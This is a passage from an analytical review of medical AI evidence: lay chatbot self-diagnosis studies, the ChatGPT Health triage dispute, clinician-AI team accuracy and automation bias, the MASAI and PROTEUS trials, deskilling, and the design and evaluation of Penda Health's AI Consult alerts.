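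The transcripts suggest two reasons why a full conversation does worse than a single message, even though it lets the user add information. Participants' follow-up questions sometimes narrowed the discussion, and new details sometimes led a model away from a correct answer. The 64% is also a little lower than the figures Bean and colleagues report for conversations, which average 69%. If 69% were used instead, the task assumptions would account for about 26 points and the outcome assumption for about 35.

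The share of the drop attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. Suppose an evaluator introduced conversation first, while the opening message was still a complete, doctor-written scenario. The model would have all the facts from the start, so conversation might lower the score by only 4 points. Switching to patient-written messages would then lower it by the other 27, instead of 12. The 4 and 27 are invented, because nobody has measured this order. The total for the two task assumptions would still be 31 points.

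That total can also change if the user's decision comes earlier in the sequence. Participants' success rate was 34%, which is 53% of the 64% rate at which models mentioned a relevant condition. If the same ratio applied to the models' 95%, introducing the user's decision first would lower performance to about 50%, a loss of 45 points. The task assumptions would then account for the remaining 16 points.

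The estimate that better benchmarks could remove about half of the gap therefore also depends on the order. Suppose a developer solved every problem with patients' messages and conversations, but users' success rate remained 53% of the model's. Performance would rise from 34% to about 50%, closing only about a quarter of the gap. If users instead adopted every correct suggestion and nothing else changed, performance would rise to 64%. Holding the 53% constant is a simplification, since a model with better information might also give more convincing explanations. Raman and colleagues present their own figures as an illustration from one study.

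### Participants who were not ill

The Oxford participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, so they felt no pain and would suffer no harm from a wrong answer. Real patients might try harder and could answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario does not mention. But they might also be frightened or confused, and they would not have a written list of their symptoms. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid exposing ill people to bad advice, and they recommend more realistic tests once chatbots do well on the scenarios.

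Low effort can't easily explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since people in both groups were playing a role and were paid the same. But it may have made the gap between models and users larger than it would be among real patients. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine or a health service website works well. A chatbot might have more of an advantage with rare diseases.

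### The ChatGPT Health dispute

A test's format can also make a model look worse than it would in use. This became a point of dispute after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined its triage, or advice on how urgently a person needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. For each of the resulting 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

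The model recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered necessary in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It recommended too much care in 65% of responses to clear cases that needed only monitoring at home.

The 52% under-triage rate depends heavily on the choice of emergencies. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health was right all 128 times. Combining the two sets would lower the under-triage rate to 17%.

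The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that reviewers were worried about the format before publication. One thought the prompts did not resemble what real patients would type and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed choices made the scoring reproducible and confirmed that they had not tried other wordings. They expected results to be no better for real users, who give less complete information.

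Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested the effect of the format with a partial replication. They gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the exam-style condition, the models had to pick a letter, could not ask questions and could use only the information in the message. In the natural condition, they answered the kind of message a patient might type, in their own words. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style condition and 70.1% in the natural one. With prompts in everyday language, correct answers on asthma rose from 12 of 25 to 20 of 25.

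A further test on asthma kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer:

| Model | Correct with a forced choice | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the five models, forcing a choice turned correct advice into apparent failures. The results were different with Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompts, which also forced a choice. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of the asthma case, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the exam-style instructions from these prompts, some models improved and others got worse. The format clearly matters, but forced choice can't fully explain the results.

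The replication's title therefore overstates its results. Even with natural messages, the models were wrong about 30% of the time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They also tested no human users. Language models wrote the scenarios and the patients' messages, and two language models judged the free-text answers.

An answer can recommend emergency care and still leave the reader unsure whether to go. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice for patients, treats such mixed signals as a safety problem because they can lead people to seek too little care or too much. A forced choice hides the problem by removing the ambiguity, and a model judge that extracts the main recommendation from a long answer may hide it too. Showing people the same answers and asking what they would do next would reveal how many understood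 the advice.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a scenario in which a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. This difference is harder to attribute to forced choice, because both versions of the prompt required the same kind of answer.

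### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. The researchers accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Better medical knowledge could have raised the models' own score for naming conditions by only about 5 points. A newer model could help far more by asking better questions and giving clearer advice.

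A member of the Oxford team argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The ChatGPT Health test only partly supports that view, because it had no human users and could not show whether people now communicate better with chatbots.

The largest study with real users supports the idea that better questions help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app who described their own symptoms. Each was randomly assigned to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model only slightly newer than those in the Oxford study. The user led the conversation in one version, and the chatbot led in the other four, either by working through standard medical questions or by choosing its own. The chatbot then listed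 possible diagnoses, and the study counted a list as correct if one of its top five matched the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a clinician.

Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average when the chatbot led. It was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

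These results suggest that a developer can reduce the losses from incomplete messages by changing the prompt, without changing the model. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not the user's decision, so they did not measure the step that accounted for the 30-point drop in the Oxford data. They also had no control group without a chatbot. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who see a clinician may differ from those who do not.

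Patients appear to like being asked questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for more context about their health questions to one that did not. The study measured opinions, which don't necessarily reflect better decisions. In the Oxford study, for example, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had named fewer relevant conditions.

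Google has also tested a chatbot with 98 real patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The conversations went encouragingly well, but with a physician watching and no comparison group, the study can't show how patients would fare if they used the chatbot alone.

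Two trials address the remaining question more directly. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China enrolled 6,360 people in *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to Veeva's listing, the trial randomly assigned participants to use either DeepSeek's model or a search engine, a comparison close to the Oxford one. The trial ended in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published results yet. In Pakistan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting participants to compare a standard chatbot with a structured one. Its designers aim to fix both failures seen in the Oxford study, where people left out symptoms and misinterpreted advice.

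## Professionals working with AI advice

Doctors can check a model's advice against the patient and their own training, which most participants in the Oxford study could not do. A doctor using a model might therefore do better than either one alone. Some do, but in several experiments the model improved doctors' performance only slightly or not at all, and the model alone did better than the doctors using it.

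### The accuracy of a team

Suppose a professional sees a model's advice and then makes the final decision. The accuracy of this team is:

P(final answer right) = P(model right) × P(final answer right | model right) + P(model wrong) × P(final answer right | model wrong)

If a model is right in 90% of cases, and a professional using its advice is right in 85% of those cases and 30% of the others, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 79.5%. That is 10.5 percentage points below the model alone.

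In 1,000 cases, this professional corrects 30 of the model's 100 errors but changes 135 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones. Rejecting right advice is called under-reliance, and accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, leads to over-reliance. Clinicians reading AI Consult's warnings and developers reviewing an agent's code can make both kinds of error.

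If a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a professional corrects 30 of its 100 errors, the professional can spoil at most 30 of the right answers without making the team less accurate than the model alone. The professional must therefore be right in about 97% of the cases where the model is right. This percentage rises as the model improves. If the model were right 99% of the time and the professional still corrected 30% of its errors, that would fix three cases in 1,000, and spoiling four right answers would make the team less accurate than the model.

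A professional working with a model can be less accurate than the model alone and still more accurate than they would be without it. If this professional would be right 75% of the time without advice, the model's advice raises their accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. An evaluator therefore needs results for the professional alone, the model alone and the two together.

### Where teams gain and lose

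*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyzes seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Clinicians did better with AI than without it in all seven studies, but they also did better than the AI alone in only three. The table shows one of those three studies and one of the other four. Its last two rows are calculated from the counts published in the paper.

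| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Team | 77% | 80% |
| Team, when the AI was right | 80% | 95% |
| Team, when the AI was wrong | 66% | 42% |

The knee radiologists were much better at resisting wrong advice, but with the AI they were still less accurate than the AI alone because they rejected so much correct advice. When answers are yes or no, a professional working with a model beats the model alone only if more than half of the professional's overrides are correct. In the knee study, 203 of 452 overrides were correct (45%), compared with 1,199 of 1,623 in the colorectal study (74%).

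Counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that teams that did worse than the AI lost more by rejecting its right advice than by following its wrong advice. In all four studies where the team trailed the AI, clinicians who started out wrong rejected the right advice more often than they took it. Knee radiologists who started with a wrong answer switched only 16% of the time when the AI was right, while those who started with the right answer kept it 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the weaker results to a "dominance trap", in which a model's strong lead discourages people from correcting it.

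The endoscopists in the colorectal study showed automation bias. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 36% of the time. But they also accepted 77% of its corrections, and the gains were larger than the losses.

Two features of these studies may have encouraged under-reliance. Clinicians may defend an answer they have already committed to, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. In the two studies that used a real AI, the teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, but two studies are too few to establish a pattern.

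### Experiments in which advice added little

One of the largest experiments on AI advice also found under-reliance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, revised from a paper first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess past chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. On average, the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not.

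Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgment. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

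Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from this experiment, which covered 227 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists' accuracy, measured by agreement with a panel of five experts, was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Those who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more from it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also tended to gain more. A typical difference between radiologists in either trait was associated with a difference in gain of under one percentage point, and the link with confidence was not statistically significant under another common measure of calibration.

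Access to GPT-4 did little to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. Raters who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (confidence interval for the difference, −4 to 8 points), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

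These scores covered reasoning as well as the final answer, so the team formula does not apply to them directly. The physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might work better with poor prompts, but that would not help a physician who dismissed its suggestions.

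A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering many fields, found that on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Some later studies found that AI helped, so the null result for GPT-4 does not extend to every medical task. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarizes a review of studies from 2025, including randomized evidence that physicians with AI made better treatment decisions than those with conventional resources alone. In Germany, radiologists who could choose to consult an AI system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms.

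### Experiments with wrong advice

An average can hide what happens when the model is wrong, so some researchers deliberately include wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

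| Radiologists' experience | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when it was wrong | Overall, by the team formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced group did better than someone who copied them all, and only slightly. The effect is probably a different size in ordinary practice, because an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be far worse than the systems in clinical use, and because no patient depended on the ratings.

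A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, and ten readers are a small sample. Still, an AI that seldom gives false alarms could do harm if readers overlook cancers it doesn't flag.

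Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model. One group's suggestions contained serious errors in half of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. So at least part of the problem may be how people take advice of any kind.

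Developers often add explanations so that users can catch errors, but a persuasive explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Campagner and colleagues suggest showing how reliable the model is on the current case, or offering alternative answers. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers' seven studies did not test them.

### Reliance in daily practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied how radiologists at a large academic health system relied on an AI tool over several years of routine work. The tool flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

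The radiologists may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened. If 20 of every 100 flags are wrong, radiologists who reject 30 must be rejecting at least 10 correct ones, and those who reject 12 must be accepting at least 8 wrong ones. To find out which errors have become more common, the health system could have specialists reread a sample of flagged scans without seeing the AI's output or the original report.

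Follow-up scans only partly show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients returned for another scan, so those who did may not be typical.

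The averages hide large differences between individuals. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive flags and others accepted nearly all of them, so one hospital can have both under-reliance and over-reliance.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI decided how many radiologists would read the images. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

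1. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
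4. About 1% of examinations carried an extra-high-risk flag. The instructions were to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines results from both publications.

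| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had already found the same reduction in workload.

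The trial tested whether AI would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval was below the 20% limit, so the procedure passed the test, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra detections at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appeared later. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without it). Many of the extra detections may be cancers caught early, which could make treatment easier. Others might never have harmed the patient, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

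Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors. The AI procedure did not find more low-grade in situ cancers, which raise particular concern about overdiagnosis. This is reassuring, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If the extra cancers were mainly ones that would otherwise have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds.

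Despite the instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI flagged as extra-high-risk. They were probably right not to recall most of the others. Transpara gave this flag to 655 women, so even if all 338 cancers found at screening had been among them, almost half of the flags would have been false alarms.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is rare in a low-scoring group, and search harder if they know that it is more common in a high-scoring group. In terms of the odds formula given earlier, the score gives the radiologist more accurate starting odds for each examination. But a low score could also make a radiologist less alert to a cancer that the AI has missed. Nothing in the interval cancer data suggests that this happened often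 enough to outweigh the benefits.

### The PROTEUS trial

A stress echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan that shows how the heart moves under exertion or medication. Clinicians use it to decide whether to refer a patient for angiography, an invasive examination of the coronary arteries. EchoGo Pro is an AI product that analyzes these scans for severe coronary disease. According to Woodward, Thulborn and colleagues (2023), clinicians in earlier reader studies were more accurate and more confident when they interpreted scans with its help. In one of those studies, their AUC reached 0.93.

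PROTEUS tested the product in practice by randomly assigning 2,341 patients at 20 NHS centers to standard decisions or to decisions made with the AI's report, then following them for six months. A committee of cardiologists judged the results. A referral counted as right if the patient had severe disease that needed treatment to restore blood flow, and a decision not to refer as wrong if the patient had an acute coronary event within six months.

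In the PROTEUS trial, the AUC of referral decisions was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without it. The trial was meant to show that AI lowered the AUC by no more than 0.05, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.22 worse to 0.39 better. The trial therefore did not establish whether adding the AI was safe or harmful.

This uncertainty arises mainly because few patients had an outcome that could distinguish the groups. Clinicians referred 85 patients, 61 of whom had significant disease. Of the patients they did not refer, 41 had an acute coronary event or died. Upton, in *PROTEUS*, attributes the uncertainty to the low number of referrals, since the researchers had planned for about 15% of patients to be referred. Upton founded the company that makes EchoGo Pro and so has an interest in this explanation, but the very wide confidence interval supports it.

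Upton also reports a possible benefit at centers that perform few of these scans, which would fit Martin's finding that less accurate radiologists gained more from AI. But this result comes from a subgroup of an inconclusive trial, so it supports running another trial more than buying the product.

### What distinguishes the two trials

Part of the contrast between MASAI and PROTEUS is statistical. MASAI recorded 600 cancers at screening and about 175 between rounds, while PROTEUS had about 100 patients with disease or a later event. The estimated gain in sensitivity was larger in PROTEUS (9 points, against 7 in MASAI), but its confidence interval ran from −22 to 40, so PROTEUS could have missed a benefit as large as the one in MASAI.

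The two AI systems were also used differently. Transpara determined how many radiologists read each examination, so the workload would have fallen even if the radiologists had ignored every mark. EchoGo Pro added a report to an otherwise unchanged process, so it could help only by changing a clinician's mind.

The steps after the decision also differed. A woman recalled after a suspicious mammogram has further tests that can confirm or rule out cancer. Referral for angiography depends partly on whether the clinician thinks an invasive procedure would help. Upton suggests that referrals fell because recent trials had found medication to be no worse. In such cases, an AI system can correctly identify disease without changing the referral decision.

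Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol recommend giving AI and radiologists separate tasks to avoid both automation bias and neglect of the AI's advice. MASAI supports this only partly, because a radiologist still read every examination and could see the AI's score.

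Other mammography studies suggest that more than one arrangement can work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which neither replacing one of two radiologists with AI nor using AI alone reduced cancer detection. In a Korean study where a single radiologist read each mammogram, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, so AI advice can help even when it doesn't replace a radiologist.

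Sánchez proposes that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, while checking a diagnosis from a language model may take as much reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helped with mammograms and not with the written cases, but would not easily explain why predictions failed to help with chest X-rays. A trial could separate the possible causes by comparing standard reading, AI that only assigns the work, AI that only marks suspicious areas, and AI that does both.

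### Loss of skill

Even helpful advice could do harm if professionals become worse at working without it. In the team formula, this would lower the chance that the final answer is right when the model is wrong. Professionals would also perform worse whenever the system was unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas during the procedure. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI, compared with 40.4% when they did not.

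Budzyń and colleagues studied how colonoscopies performed without AI changed at four Polish centers after the centers introduced AI. According to Sánchez's review, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%) in the three months afterward. The confidence interval for the decrease was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

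The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study was observational. It compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the season, other changes at the centers or a different mix of patients could have contributed. For instance, if doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last or disappear after some practice without AI.

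Sánchez found no other study that directly measured whether using AI makes professionals worse at working without it. The MASAI trial provides a weak check, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both the AI group and the standard group. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, cancer detection in the standard group should have fallen, which would also have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Detection in that group was 5.1 per 1,000 women in the interim analysis and 5.0 in the full trial, so there is little sign of a decline.

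A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test how well they all perform without it. Hospitals that already use AI everywhere could instead schedule regular sessions without it, assign patients to those sessions at random, and track each doctor's detection rate over time.

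## Alerts, timing and patient outcomes

In most of the experiments on professionals, researchers decided when a clinician saw the model's advice. In a clinic, the software has to show advice at the right time, because even good advice is of little use once the patient has left. Penda Health's AI Consult shows how much such details matter. Researchers have studied the tool since it was a button that clinicians could ignore, and a randomized trial has now measured patient outcomes.

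### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice pressed a button in the electronic record and chose a kind of feedback, such as a long consultation, a one-paragraph summary or a management plan. GPT-4o then generated the feedback, which the clinician could use or ignore.

Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians used the system in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures from the system's logs, with use rising from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months and averaging 22%. The 60% figure may describe a later month or leave out visits such as laboratory tests, where clinicians had little reason to ask for advice.

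Interviews with staff suggest why use was limited. Some clinicians saved the tool for complex or unclear cases, but this gives them no reason to use it when they are confident and wrong. Unreliable internet connections also delayed the feedback, and clinicians had little time to read it. Of their requests, 61% were for the short summary and only 15% for the long consultation.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had requested the long consultation. In 62% of these visits, the clinician left the notes unchanged after receiving the advice. The physicians found harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine, and clinicians at least partly adopted it in 67 of those cases (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on beneficial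 advice only 22% of the time.

Part of this contrast may come from how the reviewers counted. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician could therefore "adopt" harmful advice by leaving the plan unchanged, while acting on beneficial advice usually meant changing it.

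Penda's own quality team found no harmful advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain none only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. They may still agree about the worst advice, because the physicians had major safety concerns about 2.5% of responses, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of those about 8% of the time.

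### Choosing the moment for an alert

The second version, which Penda launched in January 2025, automatically checks the notes in the background and returns a green, yellow or red result. Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and it was awkward to take them back. Calling the model too early is also unhelpful, because a warning about a missing finding is useless to a clinician who is still typing it. Penda eventually chose to run a check whenever the clinician leaves one of the main fields.

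This rule caused a fault that appeared only when the parts worked together. If a red alert about an earlier field popped up while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, the clinician had to acknowledge it, and the software then treated the notes as finished. It sent the half-written notes to the model, which could return another red alert about what was missing, so clinicians could get stuck in a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda found the fault in testing, and engineers changed the trigger so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a new check.

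Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to them. Penda controlled the number of alerts mainly by including examples in the prompt of what should get each color. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, counted as red because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also produced many red alerts. These were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document far more than they normally did, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

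The design of the display mattered too. At first the tool showed only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell to flag less serious problems without interrupting clinicians, and the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

Slow responses became a serious problem only after launch, when many clinicians were using the tool at once. Penda's staff watched clinicians work at every clinic and saw that the feedback was arriving too late, which earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell to under three seconds. Penda thought reasoning models had advantages on difficult questions, but it preferred GPT-4o because clinicians were more likely to use a faster answer.

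Even an instant alert could not help clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit. Some patients had already gone to collect their medicines by the time the clinician entered the prescription and received the alert. Penda coached clinicians to document during the visit and to wait for the check before moving on, which was a major change for some of them.

### Why visits stayed red

Penda measured whether clinicians acted on the alerts by tracking the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. A clinician who fixes the problem triggers a new check, which will probably come back yellow or green. A visit can stay red because the clinician never saw the alert, didn't read it or disagreed with it.

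Some red results disappear anyway as clinicians complete their notes, so the rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Clinicians in that group had the tool in shadow mode, which meant they weren't shown its alerts. At the start of the 2025 rollout, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red result, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

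Early in the rollout, a clinician with access to AI Consult treated an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who later died. The tool generated several red alerts recommending giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgments.

In March 2025 Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to use the alerts. Colleagues who used the tool well coached the others every week, and clinical leaders presented real cases in which an alert had improved care. Clinicians were also shown their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers, and many were surprised. The rate fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow-mode group. Physicians who rated the notes found 4% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult in the first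 month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% fewer after the campaign began.

Coaching probably explains much of this change, but Penda had also spent the first month making the tool faster and more reliable. Every clinician with alerts got both the coaching and the repairs, so the study can't separate their effects. Not all of these clinicians responded. Those with the lowest left-in-red rates reached zero, while those with the highest rates got worse again toward the end.

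The share of visits whose first check was red also fell from 45% to 35% with alerts, but barely changed without them. Clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that don't trigger an alert.

The colors were an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. When clinicians chose tests, the color had no clear relationship with the physicians' ratings. A falling left-in-red rate therefore shows that clinicians are responding to the tool, but it is weaker evidence that patients are getting better care.

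### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, although the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the alerts. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each note came from. The table shows the results for the period after coaching began.

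| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The physicians often disagreed when rating the same visit. Their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, with a median of 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where it is especially hard to tell a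 better examination from a better record of one.

Two OpenAI models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that these reductions may be larger because a language model had already been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This small difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

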